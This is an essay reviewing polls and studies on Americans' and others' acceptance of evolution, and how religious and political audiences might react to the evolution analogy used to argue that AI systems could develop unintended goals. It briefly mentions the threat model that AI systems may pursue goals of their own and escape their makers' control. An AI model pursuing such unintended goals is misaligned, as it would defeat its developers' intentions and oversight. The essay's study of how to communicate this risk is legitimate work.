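Pew Research Center had a large enough sample to separate small religious groups.

| US adults, 2023–24 | Evolved, God had no role | Evolved, God guided or allowed it | Always in present form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Protestant | 6% | 65% | 26% |
| Historically Black Protestant | 12% | 67% | 19% |
| Mainline Protestant | 23% | 61% | 13% |
| Catholic | 24% | 55% | 17% |
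| Latter-day Saint (Mormon) | 8% | 73% | 17% |
| Muslim | 19% | 63% | 17% |
| Hindu | 51% | 33% | 13% |
| Buddhist | 58% | 26% | 14% |
| Jewish | 64% | 23% | 10% |
| No religion | 66% | 21% | 11% |

Under this wording, most evangelicals accept evolution, but hardly any think it happened without God's involvement. Views on evolution vary with church attendance as well as religious affiliation. *71 Percent of Americans Reject Naturalistic Evolution Despite Public School Teachings* (Foust, 2024) cites Gallup figures showing that 61% of people who attend church at least weekly took the creationist view, compared with 24% of those who rarely attend.

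The University of Michigan researchers found religious fundamentalism to be the strongest factor in rejecting evolution. In 2019, 91% of people at the bottom of their fundamentalism scale accepted evolution, compared with 32% at the top. Acceptance at the top had been only 8% in 1988. One item on the scale was agreement that "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith." That is already an opinion about science, so the scale partly overlaps with the views on evolution it is supposed to predict.

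Party differences are nearly as large, partly because the answer to this question has become a sign of which political side a person is on. Gallup found the creationist view among 55% of Republicans, 34% of independents and 24% of Democrats. Belief in God-guided evolution hardly varied, at 32%, 36% and 32%, so the parties differ over the other two answers. The Michigan researchers compared groups that were further apart politically and found that 34% of conservative Republicans and 83% of liberal Democrats accepted evolution.

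Acceptance of evolution also varies with education. In the same Gallup poll, 49% of people with a high school education or less were creationists, compared with 26% of college graduates. The most common answer among graduates, at 39%, was that humans evolved with God's guidance, while only 30% said God had no part in the process.

The polls conflict on age. In Gallup's poll, the share of creationists is similar among adults under 35 (35%) and those aged 55 and over (38%). In Research Co.'s, it rises from 29% to 57%. Research Co. didn't offer guided evolution as an answer, which could explain the difference. About a third of each age group in Gallup's poll chose that answer. If younger people with that view settled for "evolved" and older ones for "created", the result would look much like Research Co.'s. This is a guess based on two modest samples. Pew Research Center also found an age gap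 in 2014, when 72% of adults under 30 and 52% of those aged 65 and over accepted evolution.

### Other countries

Speakers outside the United States will often have an easier time using the analogy, because acceptance of evolution is higher in many other countries. Pew Research Center's *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally, but Most Support Gene Editing* (2020) found that a median of 74% accepted that humans and other living things have evolved, across 20 places surveyed between October 2019 and March 2020. Branch's *Acceptance level of evolution in twenty countries* lists the results, including 88% in Japan, 81% in Germany and France, 77% in Canada, 73% in the United Kingdom, 64% in the United States, 56% in India and 54% in Brazil. Malaysia was the only place where more people rejected evolution than accepted it, by 55% to 43%.

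These surveys offered only two answers, that humans evolved or that they have always existed in their present form, which helps explain why the American figure is far below the 80% of 2023–24. Acceptance also varied widely within countries. In Canada, 49% of Christians who call religion very important accept evolution, compared with 89% of Christians who say it matters little to them. In 18 of the 20 places, people with more education were more likely to accept evolution, with the largest gap, 27 percentage points, in Singapore.

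Acceptance of human evolution varies too much across Muslim-majority countries to generalize about Muslim audiences. Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* reports how Muslims in 22 countries answered the same two-answer question in 2011 and 2012. Acceptance was 79% in Kazakhstan, 78% in Lebanon, 63% in Morocco, 54% in Bangladesh and 30% in Pakistan, where another 32% said they did not know. In Indonesia, 55% said humans had always existed in their present form, as did 67% in Iraq. The median acceptance across the 22 countries was 53%, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Polling Muslims on evolution*.

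Those figures are old, and some of the high ones look doubtful. *Muslim undergraduate biology students' evolution acceptance in the United States* describes a 2015 survey of more than 10,000 teachers in 30 countries, in which at least 70% of the teachers in Lebanon, Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Senegal favoured special creation over evolution. It would be odd if teachers in Lebanon and Morocco rejected evolution while most of the Muslim public there accepted it. Some people may have taken "evolved over time" to mean little more than "changed". The figures could also be too low, because people were not offered a God-guided answer. When Pew offered American Muslims that answer, 82% accepted evolution, compared with 53% in 2014, when it used the two-step question.

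### A room of 100 American adults

A speaker using the analogy might begin by saying that natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, and that humans then invented contraception. In Gallup's national figures, 37% of adults believe that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years, so they deny the first premise. Another 34% believe that humans evolved under God's guidance, 24% believe that humans evolved without God, and 5% have another view or none.

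Few real audiences are a cross-section of the country. The same poll gives these rooms:

| 100 people who are ... | Evolved, God had no part | Evolved, God guided it | Created in present form |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 24 | 34 | 37 |
| Republicans | 8 | 32 | 55 |
| Independents | 24 | 36 | 34 |
| Democrats | 39 | 32 | 24 |
| College graduates | 30 | 39 | 26 |
| High school or less | 15 | 30 | 49 |

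Gallup interviewed only 318 Republicans, so the figures for that room could be off by around seven people either way. Even so, a speaker can expect about half of an audience of Republican voters, and about a quarter of an audience of graduates, to reject the premise.

### Evolution with a purpose

In the national room, a majority of 58 people accept that humans evolved. But the analogy also works only if nobody intended human desires, because it treats genetic fitness as a stand-in for what an AI developer intends and those desires as the unintended result.

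Someone who believes that God guided evolution may well think that God meant people to love music, friendship and their children for their own sake. On that view, people who care little about spreading their genes have turned out as God intended. The analogy would then be reassuring about AI training, because it would be an example of a maker succeeding through a long, indirect process.

This is an inference from the answers people chose, and none of these polls tested it. It is likely to be wrong about some of the 34. A believer can hold that God set natural laws in motion and left details such as a taste for sugar to them, and such a person could accept the analogy as readily as an atheist. If *g* is the fraction of the 34 who think that nobody specifically intended human desires, and everyone who gives God no part thinks so too, the number of people in the room who accept what the analogy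 needs is

24 + 34*g*

This ranges from 24% to 58%, depending on *g*, the share of the guided group who qualify, and is 41% if half of them do. With Pew's figures, the formula becomes 33 + 47*g*, which ranges from 33% to 80%. The polls don't measure *g*.

Pew Research Center's current wording makes it especially hard to estimate how many people believe God directed evolution, because "guided or allowed" combines a God who directed the process with a God who let it happen. Its 2005 survey came closer by asking people who accepted evolution whether a supreme being had guided it "for the purpose of creating humans" and other life as it exists today. Of all adults, 18% said yes, and 26% chose natural processes. But a person could believe God intended humans to exist without believing God intended each thing humans want.

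A survey could test the inference by first offering "God directed evolution so that humans would turn out as they are" and "God allowed evolution but did not settle how humans would turn out" as separate answers. It would then ask whether God intended particular desires, such as the taste for sweet food or the wish for sex without children, or whether nobody intended them. Finally, it would show a random half of the respondents the evolution analogy and the other half an argument for the same conclusion that doesn't mention evolution, then ask everyone how likely an AI is to develop goals its makers did not intend. If the inference is right, then among people who accept evolution, those who think human desires were intended will find the analogy less convincing than the rest do, and the difference will shrink or vanish with the other argument.

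## Whether doubters of evolution reject arguments that rely on it

People who doubt that humans evolved can still accept the evolution analogy's conclusion that AI systems could develop goals nobody intended. That conclusion does not depend on where humans came from, and people often reject one argument for a claim while accepting another. How doubters respond to the analogy depends partly on what they mean when they say that humans did not evolve. Some have never learned what biologists think, or have considered it and disagree. Others know what biologists think and are expressing their membership in a community. Researchers disagree about how much of the doubt each explanation accounts for.

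### How a fact becomes a badge

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School developed the best-known account of the second kind of doubter. *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) defines cultural cognition as the tendency of people in close-knit groups to assess disputed risks in line with their peers' prevailing view.

The account starts from the fact that nobody can check most of the science they rely on. For advice on vaccines, for example, parents ask a paediatrician. They choose one they trust, often because the doctor shares their outlook. This usually works well because doctors of every outlook mostly agree about what science has established, so parents who trust very different doctors still hear the same advice.

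When people associate the two sides of a factual question with rival groups, they may credit the evidence that suits their own group and find reasons to dismiss the rest. This is identity-protective cognition, which Kahan, in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, considers rational for each person but disastrous for everyone together. One voter's opinion about global warming has no effect on the climate, so the voter isn't harmed by being wrong, but can be harmed a great deal by disagreeing with friends and colleagues. Kahan predicts that rival groups should disagree most among their most capable members, because people who reason well should be better at finding reasons to dismiss evidence.

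Testing this requires a measure of which group someone belongs to, and Kahan has used several. For politics, he combined a seven-point scale from strong Republican to strong Democrat with a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. For religion, he combined church attendance, frequency of prayer and how important religion is to a person. In one vaccine study, he instead sorted people by how much they worried about hazards such as guns, second-hand smoke, legal marijuana and sex education. Using some opinions about risk to predict others is close to circular, so the results based on prayer and church attendance are easier to interpret.

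Opinion about global warming is a fully formed badge of political identity. In April and May 2014, Kahan asked a national sample of Americans how much risk global warming posed. Their answers correlated with their politics at 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The party and ideology scales correlated with each other at 0.64. A person's opinion about global warming was therefore as good a guide to their politics as a standard question about politics.

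### Knowing the theory without endorsing it

If rejecting evolution is partly a statement of identity, people should answer differently when a question lets them report the theory without endorsing it. The 2012 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans, tested this. Half the respondents judged whether it was true or false that humans developed from earlier species of animals. The other half judged the same statement prefaced with "according to the theory of evolution". NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* reports that 48% answered "true" without the preface and 72% with it. Similarly, 39% answered "true" to a statement that the universe began with a big explosion, compared with 60% when the statement was prefaced with "according to astronomers".

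Kahan repeated the test on evolution with a national sample of 2,000. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, reports that "true" answers rose from 55% to 81%.

Kahan also looked at who changed their answers. Everyone in the sample took an 18-item test of what he calls ordinary science intelligence, which covers basic facts, arithmetic and careful reasoning. One easy question is whether electrons are smaller than atoms. A very hard one is how likely a woman who tests positive for breast cancer is to have it, given how common the disease is and how accurate the test is. Among people with average scores, he estimated that a relatively nonreligious person had an 80% chance of calling the plain statement about evolution true, and a relatively religious person about 30%.

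Among less religious people, those with higher scores were more likely to accept evolution. Among more religious people, acceptance did not rise with scores and may have fallen slightly. Kahan estimated that even a religious person scoring in the top 1% had only a 23% chance (plus or minus 13 points) of answering "true". When the preface was added, religious and nonreligious people with the same test scores gave nearly the same answers, and in both groups people with higher scores were more likely to answer correctly.

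But the prefaced question is very easy. Someone who has never studied biology could guess from the words "theory of evolution" that the theory includes human evolution, and Kahan found the question easier than the item about electrons. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) also warns that mentioning scientists may prompt correct answers for reasons other than knowledge. To check this, the Board compared each version with a nine-point test of scientific facts. People who got the prefaced question right scored about 1.7 points higher on that test than people who got it wrong, compared with 1.1 points for the plain question. The preface therefore seems to make the question a better measure of knowledge. The answers show that many doubters know the theory includes human evolution, but hardly show that they understand how natural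 selection works.

A doubter of evolution needs little explanation to follow the analogy. A speaker can introduce it in a few words and explain in a minute how selection for reproduction led to a taste for sugar.

### Education and disagreement

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for Kahan's pattern in different data, two waves of the General Social Survey. They examined six topics: human evolution, the Big Bang, stem cell research, climate change, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. For each, they tested whether political and religious differences were larger among people who had more general education, had taken science courses, or scored higher on a science test.

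On human evolution, with 2,058 respondents, they mostly were. The gap between liberals and conservatives was wider on all three measures. The gap between religious fundamentalists and others was wider among people with more general education and among people who had taken science courses. The size of that last difference needs an example. Suppose that among people without science courses, one step up the fundamentalism scale halves the odds of accepting evolution. The estimate for people with science courses is 0.553 times as large, so for them the same step would multiply the odds by

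0.5 × 0.553 ≈ 0.28

and cut them by nearly three-quarters.

The religious gap on evolution was not reliably wider among people with higher science test scores. This result fits Kahan's account less well, although it concerns the combination closest to the one he studied. Overall, people were more likely to accept evolution if they had higher scores or trusted the scientific community.

For nanotechnology and genetically modified food, the gap did not widen on any measure. Both have caused public arguments, so controversy alone does not widen it. It widened only on topics where political or religious groups have taken sides.

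The data cannot show that education causes the disagreement. Drummond and Fischhoff consider Kahan's view that educated people are better at defending what their group believes. But they also note that earlier studies found the same widening disagreement among people who merely thought they knew a lot. Overconfidence could explain that, since people who feel well informed may give firmer answers whatever they know.

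### Evidence that knowledge matters

Kahan has argued that accepting evolution does not correlate at all with understanding it. The studies he relied on mostly tested students, often with questions tied to a particular course. For *No Missing Link* (2018), Weisberg and colleagues wrote a test for the general public and gave it to 1,100 American adults in July 2016. Its 17 questions covered inheritance, variation, natural selection and adaptation. All of them asked what scientists would say, so a creationist could score full marks without endorsing evolution. At the end of the survey, people chose one of four accounts of how plants and animals came to exist.

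| View of how plants and animals came to exist | Average knowledge score (out of 26) |
|---|---|
| God created them in more or less their current form | 11.8 |
| They developed naturally, with God guiding the process throughout | 12.3 |
| They developed naturally after God set up the process | 14.3 |
| They developed entirely naturally | 15.2 |

Each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing the last view over the first by 1.22, so five extra points would multiply them by about 2.7. Knowledge still predicted acceptance after Weisberg and colleagues accounted for religion and politics, and they concluded that views on evolution might be open to change.

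These results show that knowledge is related to belief, but the relationship is modest. Differences in belief accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and many creationists knew more than many people who accept evolution. Creationists and people who think God guided evolution throughout had almost the same scores, so knowledge of biology probably isn't what separates those two groups. The survey asked about plants and animals to avoid the personal implications of human evolution, and knowledge may matter less when people are asked about their own ancestors. Belief could also influence knowledge, because people who already accept evolution have more reason to read about it.

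More recent work suggests that some tests of knowledge partly measure belief. Hodson, Bourne and colleagues (2026), in *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*, surveyed 827 Americans, about half of them agnostics or atheists and the rest Christians and a small number of Jews. They measured knowledge by asking people how far they agreed with statements about evolution. The nonreligious group averaged 24.0 out of 30 and the religious group 21.9. In a separate experiment with highly religious Christian students, putting "according to science" before the statements raised scores substantially, apparently because some students had known the answers but declined to agree with them.

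A survey that measures knowledge by asking whether people agree with statements about evolution will therefore exaggerate how much less doubters know and how closely knowledge is tied to acceptance. Weisberg and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking what scientists would say, so their finding is better evidence of some connection between knowledge and acceptance. But Hodson and colleagues also found that the connection was weaker among religious people, who make up most doubters. The 36 Latter-day Saints in their survey scored slightly higher on knowledge than the atheists but accepted evolution less.

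### The dispute over motivated numeracy

Kahan's prediction that good reasoning makes bias worse became famous through an experiment on gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the kind of puzzle involved. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. The correct comparison is between proportions:

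223 / (223 + 75) ≈ 75%

107 / (107 + 21) ≈ 84%

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so these invented figures favour it.

Kahan and three co-authors gave people tables of this kind, sometimes about gun control and sometimes about a skin cream. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream tables, but on gun control they did better only when the right answer suited their politics. The researchers took this as evidence that people use their ability to protect their group's position.

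Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 Western Europeans with figures on immigration and found no increased polarisation among the more numerate. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counted one successful independent replication, in Australia, along with several failures and some mixed results. Kahan and a co-author had replied that the failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a national sample of 2,355 Americans, twice as large as the original, and confirmed with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. They reused the original study's numbers and added four topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and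 taxes.

Numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the political bias appeared mainly among the less numerate. Kahan's account predicts the reverse, although this difference could be due to chance. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical paper about Kahan's proposed mechanism, calls the science on whether the effect exists "hardly settled". *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, by Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, examined a wide range of scientific controversies and found surprisingly little partisan disagreement and only weak evidence that sophistication makes it worse.

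Another criticism is that these experiments, even when they work, may confuse the effect of political loyalty with the effect of prior beliefs. Republicans and Democrats differ in both their loyalties and what they already believe about gun control. Someone who has read for years that gun control fails will be suspicious of one table that shows it working, even if loyalty plays no part, just as a chemist would look for a mistake in a report that a student had turned lead into gold. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to record what each person believed about the facts beforehand.

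Stagnaro and colleagues found that people were about 8 percentage points more likely to give the right answer when it suited their political side, even after allowing for prior beliefs, and about 6 points more likely when it matched those beliefs. Group identity still seems to affect how people read evidence. The evidence that intelligence strengthens this effect is much weaker, so a speaker should not assume that a clever doubter will be harder to persuade than any other.

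### Three predictions about the evolution analogy

None of these studies tested an argument about AI, but they suggest three ways a doubter might respond to one that relies on evolution.

The doubter may reject the conclusion along with the premise, or at least see no reason in the argument to accept it. This can be perfectly good reasoning. Suppose a listener gives a 5% probability to human evolution, thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems will develop dangerous unintended goals, and would raise that to 40% if the human example were real. The listener's new estimate should be

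(0.05 × 40%) + (0.95 × 20%) = 21%

which is almost where it started. Prior belief alone is enough to produce this result, and the 6-point effect of prior belief in the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues supports it a little. If it is what usually happens, the analogy wastes a doubter's time but does no further harm.

A second possibility is that the doubter follows the argument as a hypothetical. The wording experiments support this, because they show that many doubters will readily say what follows from the theory. Kahan also cites classroom research in which students learned how evolution works without coming to believe in it. A doubter who listens this way would think that if selection had produced humans, it would have produced creatures that wanted sweet food and not descendants, and that a company training an AI might run into the same trouble. Treating the human case as a thought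 experiment may be enough to make the idea clear, but it loses the analogy's main advantage, its claim to describe something that really happened. The doubter might also regard the conclusion, like the premise, as true only according to the theory.

The doubter might instead trust the speaker less. Under cultural cognition, people judge an expert partly by whether the expert seems to be on their side. Kahan and Landrum describe parents who, once the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) became controversial, judged their paediatricians by whether they shared the views of the parents' own group. A speaker who treats evolution as something every intelligent person accepts may set off the same reaction. The doubter would then trust the speaker less on everything else, including arguments about AI that have nothing to do with biology.

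A survey could tell these reactions apart by asking about more than belief in the conclusion.

| Reaction to the analogy | Can restate the argument | Belief that AI may develop unintended goals | Trust in the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the conclusion with the premise | Often | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Follows it as a hypothetical | Yes | Rises somewhat | Hardly changes |
| Trusts the speaker less | Often | Hardly changes or falls | Falls |

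Doubters will probably vary in their reactions, and the wording is likely to matter. A listener can follow "According to the theory of evolution, our ancestors liked sugar because it helped them survive" without conceding anything, whereas a speaker who opens with "As we all know, we are just evolved apes" demands agreement at the start. Given the wording experiments, it is reasonable to expect doubters to receive the first sentence better. But those experiments measured answers to a survey question, and agreeing that a theory makes some claim is much easier than changing one's mind about AI because of it.

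### The two vaccines

Repeated use of the analogy also risks teaching people that worrying about AI belongs to the secular side of a cultural dispute. Kahan's main example of how this happens is the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that is the leading cause of cervical cancer. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Merck's HPV vaccine, Gardasil, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it for girls aged 11 to 12.

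Kahan and Landrum blame two of Merck's choices for what followed. Merck sought fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls and women because only they faced a serious enough risk. It also paid for a campaign for state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. The campaign worked through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also agreed to donate to the campaign of Texas's Republican governor, Rick Perry, who ordered compulsory vaccination there. The state legislature repealed his order after journalists uncovered the contributions. Similar proposals failed in all but one of the dozens of states that considered them.

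A few years earlier, states had added a hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with hardly any opposition. Like HPV, hepatitis B is sexually transmitted and causes cancer. But the hepatitis B vaccine was for both boys and girls, and public health officials added it through routine procedures, so most parents first heard about it from a doctor. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reports that about 90% of children received the hepatitis B vaccine even at the height of the dispute over HPV. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series, though regulators had not approved the HPV vaccine for boys until 2009.

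The comparison covers only two vaccines, which differed in several ways, so it cannot show which of Merck's choices mattered most. Experiments give the comparison some support. When people were given balanced information about the HPV vaccine, the views of those who valued traditional gender roles and individual freedom moved further from the views of those with egalitarian and communal values. Disagreement grew when news reports, or the appearance of fictional advocates, suggested that the vaccine was a matter of group conflict, even though the science was the same. Without such cues, people in all groups tended to trust public health experts.

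### Whether evolution could make AI risk a badge

The Cultural Cognition Project came close to testing this with childhood vaccines. In its survey of about 2,300 American adults, people who accepted evolution and people who rejected it overwhelmingly agreed that the benefits of vaccines were high and the risks low, so views on vaccines did not yet mark group identity. Some participants then read an opinion article that described vaccine fears, disbelief in evolution and doubt about climate change as symptoms of a spreading "anti-science virus". Others read an unrelated news story.

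The two groups furthest apart were people who worried a lot about hazards such as pollution and guns but little about marijuana or sex education, and people with the opposite worries. Among readers of the unrelated story, about 84% of the first group and 74% of the second thought the benefits of childhood vaccines outweighed the risks. The article lowered the second group's confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics' assurance that vaccines are safe from 73% to 64%, and widened the gap between the groups on that question by 14 percentage points, give or take 9. Because the first group became more favourable, the average across all readers hardly changed. A speaker who tested a message only on an audience as a whole would have missed the second group's loss of confidence.

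The experiment is evidence against showing contempt more than against mentioning evolution, because the article mocked people who reject evolution, while the evolution analogy merely assumes that they are wrong. The article also brought in climate change, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from evolution. It most clearly suggests that people who warn about AI should avoid likening those who dismiss AI risk to those who deny evolution, an easy remark to make in an argument. That would tie AI risk to the dispute over evolution, as the article did with vaccines. Using sugar and sucralose to explain a point about training does much less to signal to listeners which side they are on, though a public campaign might do so over time if it always opened with human evolution and its best-known speakers were all secular.

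Polls that break down concern about AI by party and religion can show how polarized the issue has become, and Kahan's figures offer a comparison. In his 2014 survey, about 75% of people on the left and 22% on the right said that human activity was the main cause of global warming, a gap of 53 points. On vaccines, the two most distant groups were 10 points apart. A difference of a few points on AI between Republicans and Democrats, or between evangelicals and people with no religion, would put AI much closer to vaccines than to climate change. It would also mean that people who warn about AI still have a broad audience that they could lose.

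A small overall gap can hide a growing one, so the same polls should be broken down by education. Drummond and Fischhoff found a wider political gap among more educated people on topics that have become markers of group identity, but not on nanotechnology. The most direct check would be to ask the same people about evolution and AI, as the Cultural Cognition Project did with vaccines. If people who reject evolution worry about AI as much as everyone else, AI risk has not yet become part of that dispute. Repeating the questions after a prominent book or campaign has used the analogy would show whether that was changing.

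## How religious audiences respond when evolution is presented to them

American biology teachers regularly explain evolution to students whose religion seems to rule it out. Elizabeth Barnes and Sara Brownell, who study how universities teach biology, have worked on this problem for about ten years. They think many students reject evolution because the students believe accepting it would mean giving up their faith. They also think a teacher can correct this belief without making anyone less religious. Their studies are about biology lessons but give some idea of how believers might react when a speaker brings evolution into a talk about AI.

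*Accepting Evolution Means You Can’t Believe in God* reports a survey of 1,898 college students in eight states. In it, 56.5% thought evolution was atheistic, although they could have chosen an answer that left the existence of God open. Among the most religious students, those who thought evolution was atheistic accepted it less and felt less comfortable learning about it. In a related survey, where students answered in their own words, more religious students were no more or less likely to describe evolution as atheistic. Some listeners may therefore think that a speaker who says evolution gave people a taste for sugar is also saying that God does not exist.

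### Lessons of two weeks, one day and six minutes

The early trials were small. Barnes, Elser and Brownell (2017), in *Impact of a Short Evolution Module on Students' Perceived Conflict between Religion and Evolution*, tested a two-week module on 60 students. The number who saw a conflict between religion and evolution fell by half, with declines among both religious and nonreligious students. Robin Lloyd reported in Scientific American that the researchers then cut the material to six minutes because instructors complained that they had no time for it.

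The six-minute version is the closest match to a passage in a speech. Truong, Barnes and Brownell (2018), in *Can Six Minutes of Culturally Competent Evolution Education Reduce Students' Level of Perceived Conflict*, found that eight of the ten students who had seen a conflict between evolution and their faith saw less of one afterwards. Their reasons included that the instructor had not tried to force them to accept evolution and had respected people with other views. But they also mentioned having learned more about evolution, which an ordinary lesson might have achieved. Both trials measured perceived conflict, and a student can decide that evolution and faith are compatible but still think that humans did not evolve.

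*Reframing biblical interpretation helps religious students accept evolution* (Dolan, 2025) describes a one-day lesson for 186 biology students at a private religious university, nearly all of them Latter-day Saints. The instructors suggested ways to read the Genesis creation story that do not contradict the evidence for evolution, and let students work out their own views. Acceptance of human evolution rose, and students remained as religious as before. They also read the Bible slightly less literally, though many still took the passages about Adam and Eve literally. The students answered surveys before and after the lesson, so the results do not separate its effect from that of the rest of the course.

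*Role models, compatibility, and knowledge lead to increased evolution acceptance* (2021) reports that acceptance of human evolution rose after a similar lesson at four institutions, including two campuses of Brigham Young University, but that two other institutions saw no significant change of any kind. No institution showed gains on all three parts of the test, which covered small changes within species, the emergence of new species, and human evolution.

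These methods have been recommended far more often than they have been tested. *The impact of religious cultural competence on student acceptance and comfort learning evolution* counted at least 61 studies that recommend them. Only a third used any data, and almost none both measured students before and after a lesson and compared them with students taught another way.

### A study of 6,719 students

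Aini, Supriya and colleagues (2024) tried to fill this gap in *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education are associated with increases in evolution acceptance* by surveying 6,719 students in 55 introductory biology courses in 14 states. The instructors taught as they normally would. Students reported how far they accepted human evolution before and after the lessons, and afterwards they also rated the teaching on compatibility and autonomy. Compatibility meant that the instructor had pointed out religious scientists, religious leaders or church members who accept evolution. Autonomy meant that the instructor had let students make up their own minds.

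Students gave average ratings of 3.77 for compatibility and 4.79 for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 6. In other words, most students felt free to disagree, but fewer had heard much about believers who accept evolution.

Autonomy went with higher acceptance in every group, religious or not. The researchers converted survey answers to a scale measured in logits, on which one step up multiplies the odds of choosing a higher answer over the one just below it by about 2.7. Each extra logit of perceived autonomy went with a rise of 0.08 points in acceptance. If two students began with the same views and one reported two more logits of autonomy, that student would be expected to finish

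2 × 0.08 = 0.16

points higher. Compatibility had a clear association only among highly religious Christians, at 0.04 points per logit, or half as much. These are small differences, though a teacher can produce them at almost no cost.

These associations may not be effects of the teaching. Students rated their instructor and reported their final views in the same survey, and their views may have influenced their ratings, since someone who has come to accept evolution has less reason to feel pressured into it. Aini and colleagues adjusted for students' prior beliefs and understanding, major, gender and race, but such adjustments can't rule this out. They also checked the ratings against recordings and course materials from six instructors. Researchers who examined these materials agreed with the majority of students 92.3% of the time about which practices were present.

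The study is also of little use to a speaker with a Muslim or Jewish audience. Highly religious Christians made up 16.3% of the sample, or about 1,100 students. Highly religious students of all other faiths made up 1.2%, or about 80, and the researchers had to group Muslims, Jews, Hindus and Buddhists together.

### Does the speaker have to be a believer?

A teacher can also be the example of a religious person who accepts evolution. In *The positive effect of role models in evolution instruction*, Holt, Ogden and Durham (2018) studied 819 students at a public university in the western United States, 84% of them Latter-day Saints. Two instructors taught eight classes between them. One was a devout Latter-day Saint who was open about this faith in two classes and hid it in a third. The other never mentioned religion.

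Holt and colleagues examined several possible influences on the students, including the type of lesson, whether the class discussed the nature of science, and how religious the students were. Only having an openly devout instructor was linked to a fall in both creationist reasoning and perceived conflict. The result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on one instructor. All 464 of that instructor's students also had lessons based on published evidence, with human examples, and classes on the nature of science that included quotations from religious leaders. Only 224 of the other 355 students had the same combination. The analysis also treated students as independent of one another, although they sat in just eight classes, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Holt and colleagues acknowledged this and interpreted their results cautiously.

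Speakers who leave religion out may still be taken for non-believers. According to the teaching assistants, many students assumed that the instructor who said nothing about religion was a non-believer, and one student asked outright during a discussion whether their instructor believed in God.

A speaker who isn't religious can still use these methods. In May 2025, Aini, Edwards and colleagues published the randomised controlled study that the field had lacked. Students watched either a lesson on evolution without conflict-reducing practices, or one that included them, presented by either a Christian or a nonreligious instructor. Students who saw the practices perceived less conflict and accepted human evolution more, and the two instructors were about equally effective. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the 2024 survey that the practices themselves make a difference.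 The result also suggests that the devout instructor's success in the study by Holt and colleagues came partly from what the instructor told students, or from how much weight Latter-day Saints give to religious authority.

### Using the findings in a talk about AI

Someone giving a talk about AI only needs listeners to follow a comparison and keep listening, which is much easier than getting students to accept evolution, as a biology teacher wants to do. It therefore matters little to the speaker that the gains in acceptance were small. It matters more that students felt less conflict and noticed when an instructor respected them, since both affect whether doubters will keep trusting a speaker.

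The easiest method to borrow is telling listeners they are free to disagree, which takes one sentence, such as "Biologists explain our taste for sugar this way, and you can make up your own mind about that." This method was associated with higher acceptance in every group in the large survey, and it requires no theology. Attributing the account to biologists also lets people follow it without endorsing it. Hodson and colleagues saw this when they added "according to science" to their test. One student who saw that wording scored 26% on acceptance of evolution and 83% on knowledge of it.

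Telling an audience that faith and evolution are compatible is riskier, because it is a religious claim and churches disagree about it. *Barriers to teaching evolution in higher education* quotes the Catholic archbishop Gianfranco Ravasi as saying, "What we mean by evolution is the world as created by God." It also quotes the president of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, who called evangelical Christianity and evolution "incompatible beliefs". A Southern Baptist may reasonably wonder what qualifies an AI researcher to say the two are compatible. Mentioning that some Christian biologists accept evolution avoids this problem, because it is a fact.

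Teaching that evolution is compatible with faith could also weaken the analogy, which depends on human desires being unintended. The lessons encourage students to see evolution as something God could have used. A speaker who takes this approach could persuade a doubter that evolution is no threat to faith, but also give them a reason to think humans turned out as planned. None of these trials tested this, since they went no further than measuring whether students accepted evolution.

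The settings differ too. Students in the large survey had enrolled in a biology course, expected to hear about evolution, and earned extra credit for answering questions. People at a talk about AI have come for a different subject. Six minutes on religion and evolution would take up nearly a third of a 20-minute talk, and a listener might well ask why the speaker chose an example that needed so much preparation.

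### A reviewer at an intelligent design outlet

At least one detailed response to the AI argument comes from a source that might be expected to object to evolution. Mind Matters is a website published by the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains features of living things better than undirected processes such as natural selection do. In 2025 the site ran a series by the software architect Brendan Dixon on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, beginning with *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious*.

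Dixon summarised the book's case in three steps: companies grow modern AI instead of crafting it, whoever grows something loses control over what it becomes, and the resulting minds will pursue goals of their own. To illustrate the loss of control, he repeated the book's point that evolution could have gone another way if random events had been different. He did not dispute that point in his summary, and in his next two articles he attacked the argument without questioning whether humans evolved.

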